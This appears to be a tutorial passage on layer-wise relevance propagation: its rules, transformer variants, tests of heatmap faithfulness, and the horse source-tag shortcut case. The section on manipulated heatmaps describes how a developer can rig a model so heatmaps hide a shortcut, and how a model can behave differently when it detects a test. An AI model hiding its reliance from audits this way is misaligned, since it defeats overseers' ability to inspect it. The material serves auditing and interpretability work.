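| Bounded-input rule | 2.33 | 2.67 | 5 |

Under the z⁺-rule, h1 passes 1 unit of relevance to the object and 2 to the tag. The tag's contribution to h2 is negative, so the object receives all of h2's relevance, and the totals are 3 for the object and 2 for the tag. The γ-rule splits h1's relevance in the same way. For h2, it uses contributions of 4 from the object and −1 from the tag, so the object receives about 2.67 and the tag about −0.67. This brings the totals to about 3.67 for the object and 1.33 for the tag.

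Removing the tag, as before, leaves the score at 5, whereas the z⁺ heatmap, read as a forecast, implies a drop of 2. LRP-0 correctly implies no change, but it assigns the tag no relevance, even though the tag can raise the score on its own. The z⁺ heatmap is more useful for finding shortcut features because it at least identifies the tag as a candidate. Finding out whether the tag affected the score requires an intervention test.

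Conservation does not help with the choice, because seven of the eight rows add up to 5. One of those seven is the flat rule, which uses nothing the network has learned about these two inputs.

### Composites

Most analysts of image networks now combine rules. A typical composite uses LRP-0 or the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the γ-rule or αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, and an input rule at the pixels. The layers near the output separate the classes, so a rule there should keep negative contributions. Nyiri and Gibaru explain that smoothness matters more in the lower layers because they directly shape the heatmap people see.

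"Composite" LRP refers to different combinations of rules in different papers. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) combines LRP-0, the ε-rule and the γ-rule under the name LRP-CMP. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which tests attribution methods for geoscience, uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, and also includes a variant with the flat rule.

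Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) quantified comparisons that had previously been made by eye in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. On photographs of objects, composites placed more relevance on the object and distinguished better between classes than a single rule used throughout. The better class discrimination is good evidence for composites. The greater relevance on the object is weaker evidence in a search for shortcuts, because the heatmap should mark the background if the classifier relies on it.

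In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), switching to a composite made the heatmaps for an age-prediction network much easier to interpret. The new heatmaps showed baldness as evidence for both the youngest group (0 to 2) and the oldest (over 60), and as evidence against the 25 to 32 group. A network could plausibly use baldness this way, but a heatmap that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily accurate.

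An older comparison, however, favoured less smooth rules. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, replaced the most relevant pixels with random colours, one after another, and measured how quickly the class score fell. On two large image datasets, all three ε settings they tried did better than the αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1, and the z⁺-rule did worst. Yet Montavon and colleagues recommended the z⁺-rule as the default for hidden layers a year later. Binder and colleagues compared single rules, so their result doesn't count against composites, but it does show that the smoothest heatmap need not best identify influential pixels.

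The choice also depends on the data. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that a small ε works well for convolutional networks that read text, while composites work well for images. Achtibat and colleagues likewise saw little noise in heatmaps for language models but a lot in those for vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. To compare methods, they removed the least relevant pixels first, then repeated the test with the most relevant first, and measured the area between the two score curves, where larger is better. For an existing version of LRP on one vision transformer, this area was 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule. Their own treatment of attention raised the larger value only to 6.19. They add that γ needs tuning for each model and dataset.

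Montavon and colleagues suggest trying several rules and selecting one by a pixel-removal test of this kind. Choosing a rule by how its heatmap looks is risky, because an analyst who tries rules until the heatmap highlights the horse may discard the rule that highlighted the source tag.

### Canonization

Two networks can compute the same function with differently arranged layers, and most rules will then give them different heatmaps. Canonization rewrites a network in a standard form before LRP runs. Its main use is to remove batch normalization, a layer that rescales each neuron's sum to keep training stable. After training, the layer applies fixed numbers. It turns a sum s into

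g × (s − m) / d + c,

where m and d are a stored mean and spread, and g and c are learned. This is only a multiplication and an addition, so the preceding layer can absorb it. Each weight w_ij becomes (g/d) × w_ij, and the constant b_j becomes (g/d) × (b_j − m) + c. The outputs don't change.

Merging batch normalization into the preceding linear layer may change the heatmap a great deal. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and batch normalization multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 3, giving an output of 1. If a program passes relevance through the normalization unchanged and then applies the z⁺-rule, the first input gets all of it. After merging, the contributions are −3 and 1 and the constant is 3, so the z⁺-rule gives the inputs' share to the second input. The merged version is right about the direction, since the first input lowered the final output. LRP-0 would give the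 same result with or without merging if it treated the normalization as a separate layer and counted the constants, because LRP-0 equals gradient times input and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes.

A normalization layer can't be merged if it computes its normalizing values afresh for each input. Binder and colleagues studied an early layer of this type, which divides a neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with its neighbours' activations. They used a Taylor expansion that can give negative relevance to the neighbours that suppress the neuron. With the ε-rule on small photographs, this reduced the area under the score curve from 37.10, obtained by ignoring the normalization, to 35.47 (lower is better).

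### Attention and layer normalization

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, pose the same difficulty in more places. A transformer processes tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. In an attention layer, every token has three vectors, called its query, key and value. The layer compares a token's query with all the keys, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the weighted sum of the values:

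output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V,

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The earlier rules assume fixed weights, but here the weights also depend on the input.

Applying the ε-rule to each factor of a product in turn breaks conservation because it counts the relevance twice. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2. The rule gives 2 to the value when it treats the weight as fixed, and 2 to the weight when it treats the value as fixed, so the total doubles to 4. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the product's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so the method gives them equal shares.

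However, the equal split depends on how a program groups its multiplications. Multiplying three factors in one step gives each a third of the relevance. If the program multiplies two of them first and then the third, the first two get a quarter each and the third gets half, even though the product is the same.

Another problem with the softmax is that its outputs are non-zero even when all its inputs are zero. With two zero inputs, for example, both outputs are 0.5. A method that conserves relevance must assign relevance to those zeros, and the layer below then divides it by a number close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues tested two conserving rules for the softmax on the language model Llama 2, and these produced relevances with magnitudes of up to 10¹⁵ and heatmaps that looked like random noise. AttnLRP's values for the same text stayed between −4 and 4.

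AttnLRP treats part of the softmax output as a hidden constant that absorbs relevance. If x_i is an input, s_i the matching output and R_i^out that output's relevance, then

R_i = x_i × (R_i^out − s_i × Σ_j R_j^out).

For softmax inputs of 1.10 and 0, the outputs are about 0.75 and 0.25. If these outputs have relevances of 2 and 1, the inputs receive about −0.27 and 0, and the rest goes to the constant. This is gradient times input for a single layer, so adding 1 to both inputs changes their relevances to about −0.52 and 0.25, even though the outputs stay the same.

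Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, so a linear approximation at the actual input assigns nearly all the relevance to its constant term (over 99% with common settings). AttnLRP follows earlier work by Ali and colleagues in treating the standard deviation as a fixed number, which makes the layer linear and preserves the relevance.

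Ali and colleagues also treated the attention weights as fixed, so relevance flows only through the values. This is stable but does not explain why the model attended to one token instead of another. In the removal test on Wikipedia text with Llama 2, their method scored 7.85 and AttnLRP scored 10.93. The difference was larger on Mixtral, which has extra softmax layers that route tokens to specialised subnetworks. The most relevant token lay within the correct answer for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with the older method.

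AttnLRP isn't always better than the older rules. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested whether relevance falls on the grammatical subject when a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. On a small Llama 3 model, AttnLRP placed the subject among the two most relevant tokens in 88.4% of cases, compared with 69.0% for the older rules. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the figures were 70.5% for AttnLRP, 73.8% for the older rules and 86.7% for ALTI-Logit, a different attribution method. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between such similar architectures, so a rule that worked on one family of transformers needs to be tested again on the next.

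Later work has focused on what AttnLRP leaves out or makes difficult. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for a token's position, which a transformer uses alongside the token itself. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance with the effect of removing one input at a time. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients, so it doesn't need a new implementation for every type of layer. It processes an operation once it has all the relevance from later operations, and it can postpone dividing relevance until the necessary values are available. AttnLRP is still in use. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applies it to models that combine text with images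 or sound.

### Signs of a bad choice

A speckled heatmap, in which neighbouring pixels have opposite signs for no visible reason, is an easily recognised sign of a poor choice of rule. It is typical of LRP-0, or of LRP-ε with a very small ε, in a deep image network. The gradients of such networks change erratically between similar inputs, and the relevance scores from these rules follow the gradient closely. Using the γ-rule or z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers usually reduces the speckle. Montavon and colleagues also suggest computing heatmaps for several copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels, then shifting the heatmaps back and averaging them.

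Relevances far larger than the output score are a sign of small denominators. Nyiri and Gibaru blame these for the poor heatmaps of LRP-0 and propose a rule that multiplies contributions instead of dividing by their sum, but it does not conserve relevance exactly. In a pure LRP-0 pass through a ReLU network, however, the small denominators cancel because of the link to the gradient described earlier. The danger is greater in a composite, because if the flat rule in one layer gives a nearly inactive neuron a full share of relevance, LRP-0 in the layer below will divide that share by a number close to zero.

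To check for programming errors, Arras and colleagues recommend setting all the constants in the network to zero and confirming that the input relevances add up to the output score. The check needs a negligible ε, and AttnLRP's softmax rule would fail it by design. Passing the check shows that the program conserves relevance, but the flat rule would pass too.

Heatmaps that look almost the same for every class suggest that too many layers use the z⁺-rule. The usual remedy is to use a signed rule near the output. The network itself can also cause diffuse heatmaps, because a long series of fully connected layers spreads relevance over too many neurons. Montavon and colleagues advise using few such layers.

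### Software

Few people need to program the rules themselves. Zennit, a toolbox for the PyTorch library, attaches a rule to each layer and replaces the usual gradient calculation with LRP. It includes ready-made composites and can merge batch normalization into adjacent layers. LXT, the toolbox for AttnLRP, covers transformers such as Llama and is under active development.

Both replace parts of the ordinary backward pass. Arras and colleagues get the same relevances more simply by rewriting a few operations so that their outputs stay the same but their gradients change, and then computing gradient times input as usual. For instance, to split a product's relevance equally between its factors, they write the product as half of itself plus another half that the software treats as a constant. This halves the gradient and therefore each factor's relevance. With this method, AttnLRP ran 1.5 to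 2 times as fast as in the early 2025 version of LXT. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes its relevances with the same kind of modified gradient in a single backward pass, whereas a method that removes tokens one at a time needs a forward pass for every token.

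## Testing whether a heatmap reflects what the model uses

Researchers can better test a heatmap's accuracy by changing the image, the task or the network and measuring the effect. Neither the conservation check nor its appearance can establish whether the heatmap is accurate.

### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Pixel flipping is the pixel-removal test from the comparison of propagation rules. If a heatmap has found what the network uses, removing the most relevant parts first should make the class score fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, worked out the procedure for photographs. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 most relevant regions one after another, which changed 15.7% of the image. Their summary measure is the area over the perturbation curve,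 or AOPC:

AOPC = average over images of Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) / (L + 1),

where f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score after k replacements and the sum runs from k = 0 to L, the number of replacements. Suppose three replacements take a score of 10 to 6, then 5, then 5 again. The drops are 0, 4, 5 and 5, so the AOPC is 14 / 4 = 3.5. A heatmap that ranks the same three regions in a different order might give scores of 9, 8 and 5, and an AOPC of 8 / 4 = 2.

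Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP scored highest on all three, and deconvolution, an older method that projects activations back to the pixels, came next. On one dataset, sensitivity analysis did worse than removing regions in random order. The network had been trained on a different collection of photographs, and Samek and colleagues suggest that this made its gradients unreliable on these images. Any test of this kind needs the random order as a baseline, since removing enough of an image in any order will usually lower the network's score.

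The result also depends on what replaces the removed region. Samek and colleagues used random colours because they count a region as highly relevant only if replacing it with arbitrary content lowers the score. But coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the noise itself may lower the score. Other fillings can leave the cue in place. If a classifier responds to a black bar at the edge of the image, painting the bar black removes nothing, and a correct heatmap gets a poor result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, filled the regions from a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different fillings give different measurements. Theirs would erase the lettering of a source tag but preserve much of a cue that consists of background colour.

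One proposed remedy is to remove the most relevant pixels from every training image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The gaps are then familiar to the network. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that this evaluates a different network from the one in use. This is a serious problem when the original network relies on a shortcut. If a heatmap correctly marks the source tag, the new network never sees a tag and may learn to recognise horses instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and the correct heatmap appears to have marked something unimportant.

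Redundant cues make removal tests harder to interpret, even without retraining. If either of two tags is enough for a high score, removing one changes nothing, and the score drops only when both are gone.

### Tasks with a known answer

CLEVR-XAI tests heatmaps without altering images, by using questions whose answers depend on known parts of the image. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only the sphere's pixels show the answer, and the program that drew the scene records which pixels those are. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 harder ones that may involve several.

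Two measures compare a heatmap with the recorded pixels. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of relevance that lies on the right object:

mass accuracy = relevance on the object / total relevance.

Relevance rank accuracy uses the relevance values only to rank the pixels. If the object covers 100 pixels, the score is the share of the 100 most relevant pixels that lie on the object.

The network Arras and colleagues tested answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly, and the table shows mean mass accuracy for those correct answers. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass.

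| Method | All correct answers | Very confident answers | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

A network might still work out an object's shape from the empty space around it, in which case relevance outside the object would be correct. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. For the three best methods, accuracy rose by at most 0.02, so the recorded pixels are a reasonable standard.

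The scores are less comparable than they appear in the table, because Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the benchmark itself. Ordinary users can't do this, because they don't have the correct answers to check against. The settings matter. Integrated Gradients, for example, scored only 0.27 when it started from a black image. The settings also included ten ways of combining a pixel's colour values, and those that squared the values worked best for mass accuracy. Squaring makes a heatmap look more concentrated. If the object has a relevance of 3 and the background has 1, the object's share is 75%, but after squaring it is 90%.

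CLEVR-XAI also excludes shortcuts by design, since objects appear in random places and the background carries no information. LRP's result shows that it can locate a valid cue in a small network. Finding shortcuts requires this ability but is harder. For language models, grammar can take the place of the recorded pixels, as in the 2025 subject–verb test with Llama 3 and GPT-2.

In CLEVR-XAI, LRP did best with the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer and the bounded-input rule at the pixels, and did very poorly with the ε-rule in every layer. But the z⁺-rule does badly in tests that change the network instead of the image.

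### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be explaining it.

They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. If a heatmap for a medical scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or shuffled ones, a doctor can't learn from it how scans relate to diagnoses.

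Plain gradients changed in both tests. In the weight test, Guided Backpropagation heatmaps hardly changed. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the relevances were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost immediately if the comparison kept the signs, but stayed much higher if it used absolute values. Multiplying by the input copies the image's structure into the heatmap, so a recognisable bird is not evidence that the network uses the bird. An edge detector, which involves no network, produces similar pictures.

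Adebayo and colleagues' result for gradient times input also applies to LRP-0 in a ReLU network, although they did not test LRP directly. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested several LRP rules and found that the z⁺-rule fails because its heatmaps stay almost the same even when some convolutional layers have random weights.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

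LRP passes relevance down one layer by multiplying it by a matrix. Each column of the matrix holds the fractions that one upper neuron gives to the neurons below. Under the z⁺-rule, no fraction is negative and each column adds up to 1, so every layer mixes the relevances together and no subsequent step separates them.

Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 0.3 to the second. The second passes 0.4 to the first neuron below and 0.6 to the second. The table shows how one unit of relevance spreads when it starts at the first neuron and when it starts at the second, as it would when explaining two different classes.

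| Layers passed | Start at first neuron | Start at second neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |

After ten layers the difference is about 0.000006, and the two classes have practically the same heatmap. Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix if the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Every column of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so multiplying the matrix by any relevance vector gives the same pattern. The layers above can change only the pattern's strength or sign, and scaling the heatmap for display removes the difference in strength.

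Fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convolutional layers mix relevance only between nearby positions, so the loss is slower there and partly local.

To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues put two sets of random relevances into an upper layer and compared the resulting patterns further down using cosine similarity, where 1 means the patterns are identical up to scale. On 200 ImageNet photographs, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for most of the modified rules. For one photograph, the z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

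| LRP rule | Result in Sixt and colleagues' analysis |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Does not converge |
| z⁺-rule | Converges, by proof and in tests |
| w²-rule and bounded-input rule | Covered by the proof, since their fractions are non-negative |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges in tests |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 in dense layers, αβ-rule in convolutional layers | Heatmap changes coarsely on VGG-16; problem remains on ResNet-50 |

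The last row matters most in practice because most analysts now use composites. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, so the signed rule near the output covers little of the network. Its last convolutional layers operate on a 7 by 7 grid, and a few 3 by 3 filters can mix relevance across the whole grid.

The main analysis leaves out the γ-rule. With a finite γ, some fractions remain negative, so the proof does not apply. But the proof doesn't apply to α = 2, β = 1 either, and that rule still converged. An analyst who uses the γ-rule should compare heatmaps for different classes on the network in question.

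This failure can mislead a search for shortcuts. A z⁺ heatmap may mark a source tag simply because the early layers respond to its sharp lettering, whether or not the last layer counts the tag towards "horse". The same rule could still do well on CLEVR-XAI because the question enters partway through the network and changes the activations there, which can direct relevance to the right object.

### What the randomization test gets wrong

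Binder and colleagues, a team that includes several of LRP's developers, replied that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. In a pixel-flipping test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with pixels replaced by blurred versions, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Those three methods did better on the randomization test.

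Part of their explanation concerns the way the test measures similarity. A common measure, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Take variances of 1 and C = 0.01. Two identical patches give 2.01 / 2.01 = 1, while two patches of unrelated noise give 0.01 / 2.01, or about 0.005. Since the test rewards low similarity, a method that returns random noise gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

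Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing the upper layers changes a network less than it seems to. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, and a correct heatmap will leave it blank both before and after randomization. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past each block unchanged. When they randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar.

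Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two sets of neurons of equal size feed into the same neuron through random weights, and the activations in one set are at least ten times as large as those in the other. If the strong set contributes positively, the weak set has about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to Binder and colleagues' formula. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually stand out in the heatmap, whatever the weights in the layers above.

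These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check for whether randomization has any effect, and they agree that a heatmap should change when the model's behaviour does. Their reply does not answer the evidence against the z⁺-rule, because Sixt and colleagues' proof involves neither random weights nor SSIM, and the cat and spaniel heatmaps came from an intact network.

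In a different defence, Arras and colleagues argue that it is unsurprising for heatmaps of different classes to look alike, because an image classifier detects the features for all its classes before the last layer combines them. This can explain some of the similarity, but the last layer weights those features differently for each class, and an explanation of one class should reflect those weights. A heatmap that uses the z⁺-rule in every layer is better treated as a map of what the network responds to than as evidence for a particular answer.

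Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* why such heatmaps nevertheless look convincing. Rules that drop negative terms align the backward signal with the input image. They prove that, for a network with random weights and one very wide hidden layer, the result is approximately the image itself. They argue that this alignment makes the heatmaps easy to read, improves their pixel-flipping scores and makes them insensitive to random weights. A clean outline and a good pixel-flipping score are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence for the z⁺-rule.

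### Manipulated heatmaps

People can also deliberately make a heatmap misleading. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that small changes to an image can alter its heatmap while the prediction stays the same. Anders and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can get a similar effect by altering the model. Both are possible because the prediction depends on the score for the image itself, while many heatmaps also depend on how the score changes when the image changes slightly.

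The invented horse classifier's score is 2 × (horse shape) + 5 × (source tag), so an image with a shape of 3 and a tag of 1 scores 11. If two patches of sky, u and v, are equally bright in every ordinary photograph, the developer can add 100 × (u − v) to the score without changing any prediction on those photographs, because the term is always zero. When both patches in this image have a brightness of 1, LRP-0 then gives relevances of 6 to the shape, 5 to the tag, 100 to u and −100 to v, which still add up to 11. Scaling by the largest value leaves the tag with only 5% of full colour, so it is easy to overlook. But the classifier relies on the tag as much as before, since removing it still lowers the score from 11 to 6.

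Small changes to an image can greatly alter its heatmap, even when they are not designed to. In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) added small perturbations meant to change a network's prediction on simple images of digits and clothing. They measured how many of the most relevant pixels were the same before and after. The overlap was often low even when the attack failed to change the prediction.

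An auditor should therefore not rely much on finished heatmaps from a developer. Access to the model's weights helps, because the auditor can choose the rules and compare several methods, though a determined developer could prepare for the common rules and methods. Disagreement between methods does not prove tampering. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

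An auditor who can submit images can run intervention tests even without access to the weights. These tests are harder to fool, but a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Sixt and colleagues mention a biased classifier whose bias is hidden from LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods that vary the input and record the output. The altered images should therefore look as ordinary as possible, so cropping the tag out of a real photograph is better than covering it with grey.

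### Percentiles over sampled networks

Training data never determine a network's weights completely, and slightly different weights may give a different heatmap. *How Much Can I Trust You?* introduced Bayesian LRP, which measures this variation. It draws many plausible sets of weights, computes an LRP heatmap for each, and reports a chosen percentile of the relevances at every pixel.

The simplest way to sample versions of the network is to leave dropout on after training. Dropout switches off random neurons, so each run uses a slightly different network. In these experiments, 100 versions were enough for a coarse picture. A pixel with positive relevance at the 5th percentile is positive in about 95% of the heatmaps. In a photograph that the network classified as a castle, ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a lamppost. At the 5th percentile, the castle's relevance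 stayed positive but the lamppost's turned negative, so whether the lamppost supported "castle" depended on which version of the network LRP explained.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested low and high percentiles on 10,000 images of digits pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. When networks were sampled with dropout, ordinary LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.918. The cautious 5th-percentile heatmap raised this to 0.988 but left much of the digit unmarked, while the 95th percentile covered more of the digit but had a mass accuracy of 0.870. The 5th percentile isn't always better than ordinary LRP. When networks were sampled with the Laplace approximation instead, its mass accuracy was 0.783, against 0.846 for ordinary LRP.

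Percentiles measure how much a heatmap varies between networks, not whether the propagation rule is right. If the z⁺-rule doesn't take the last layer into account in any sampled network, all the heatmaps may still agree, and the percentile heatmap will look reliable. A percentile heatmap also combines values from different networks, so its relevances may not add up to any one network's score.

### A checking routine

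Each of these checks can expose a problem that the others miss. For a new network, an analyst can run them in this order:

1. Record the rule for each layer, the output score and any scaling, and run the conservation check where the rules should conserve relevance.
2. Compute heatmaps for the predicted class and a clearly different class. If they are nearly identical, use a signed rule in more of the upper layers.
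3. Randomize the last layer and compare the signed relevances. Treat the result as pass or fail.
4. Run pixel flipping with at least two kinds of replacement, and include a random order as a baseline.
5. Repeat the heatmap on slightly altered copies of the image or on versions of the network sampled with dropout, and distrust regions that change sign.
6. Run an intervention test on the suspected shortcut feature, using images that look ordinary.

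## Reading heatmaps for single predictions and confirming a shortcut

An intervention test requires a suspected cue. Pfungst had to notice that questioners moved their heads before he could make the movement on purpose. Similarly, an analyst has to decide which part of an image to edit, and heatmaps of single predictions can suggest candidates.

### From heatmap to intervention test

A typical search has five steps.

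1. Choose a class and draw a random sample of images that the model classifies correctly and confidently. Test accuracy counts these as successes, so studying only the model's errors could miss the shortcut.
2. Compute a heatmap of that class's score for each image, and look for strong positive relevance away from the object.
3. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "the text in the bottom left corner raises the horse score".
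4. Remove the suspected cue from images that contain it, add it to images of other classes, and record the changes in score and predicted class.
5. Make a control edit of the same size, such as erasing a patch of grass or adding a different piece of text. If this changes the score just as much, the model may be responding to the editing itself.

The sample has to be large enough to include the cue. If a fraction p of the images contain it, a random sample of n images includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a cue in 20% of the images, a sample of ten includes the cue 89% of the time. For a cue in 1% of them, a sample of ten includes it only about 10% of the time, and a 95% chance requires about 300 images.

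Step 4 tests both removing and adding the cue because the two edits can give different results. Suppose the invented horse classifier outputs "horse" whenever its score, 2 × (horse shape) + 5 × (source tag), exceeds 4. Removing the tag from the photograph that scored 11 lowers the score to 6, so the output is still "horse". But adding the tag to a photograph of an empty field gives a score of 5, so the classifier outputs "horse" even though there is no horse in the photograph.

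The second kind of edit also yields a simple measure of reliance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class in question. They add the cue to each one and calculate

spurious score = images that switch to the class / images edited.

If the model's prediction changes to "horse" for 180 of 200 edited images, the spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as relying on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

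### The source tag on horse photographs

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on it, and Lapuschkin and colleagues later described the case in more detail.

The model at fault was a Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network. It describes the edges in many small patches of an image, summarises how these descriptions differ from 256 typical patterns, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. LRP can still explain it because each stage consists of sums that can be divided into contributions. LRP's last step uses the flat rule to spread each patch's relevance over its pixels, so the heatmaps are coarse. The other model was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

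The table gives each model's average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images containing the object above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network | Main relevance in the Fisher vector heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Source tag, hurdles |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool texture |
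| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | |

The two models seemed equally good at recognising horses, but their heatmaps for the same photograph differed. The deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's was in the bottom left corner. That corner contained a small copyright tag naming the source of the photograph. About 20% of the horse images had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left, and the tags were distinctive of that class. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed them for almost a decade.

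They then erased the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The deep network's prediction and heatmap hardly changed. Next, they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse. It had not done so without the tag, which rules out the meadow as the cause.

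These edits show that the tag could decide the prediction, but not that it accounted for the whole 80.45%, since about four fifths of the horse images had no tag. Many of the untagged images showed riding tournaments, where the classifier relied on hurdles and other obstacles.

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why only one model learned the tag. The Fisher vector classifier summarizes each of eight image areas separately, including the four quarters, so a cue that always appears in one corner has its own inputs to the linear classifier. The deep network had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses. The training data also differed, since Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the deep network on PASCAL VOC 2012, while the Fisher vector classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007. The comparison therefore can't show that deep networks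 in general resist this shortcut.

A later result suggests that they do not. *How Much Can I Trust You?* applied Bayesian LRP to a VGG16, a standard deep image network, trained on the 2007 edition. The tag had positive relevance even in the cautious 5th-percentile heatmap. Bykov and colleagues reported the same effect in a follow-up. The VGG16 evidence is weaker than the evidence against the Fisher vector classifier because it consists of two example heatmaps, with no test of removing or adding the tag.

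### Boats, water and the outside-to-inside ratio

A tag is easy to spot once a heatmap marks it. General use of the background is harder to judge by eye, so Bach and colleagues introduced a ratio that compares relevance outside and inside the box that annotators drew around the object:

μ = mean relevance outside the box / mean relevance inside the box.

In Lapuschkin and colleagues' version, both means include only pixels with positive relevance. Suppose 2,000 such pixels inside the box have a total relevance of 40, and 500 outside have a total of 30. The means are 0.02 inside and 0.06 outside, so μ = 3. The analyst then averages μ over all images of the class.

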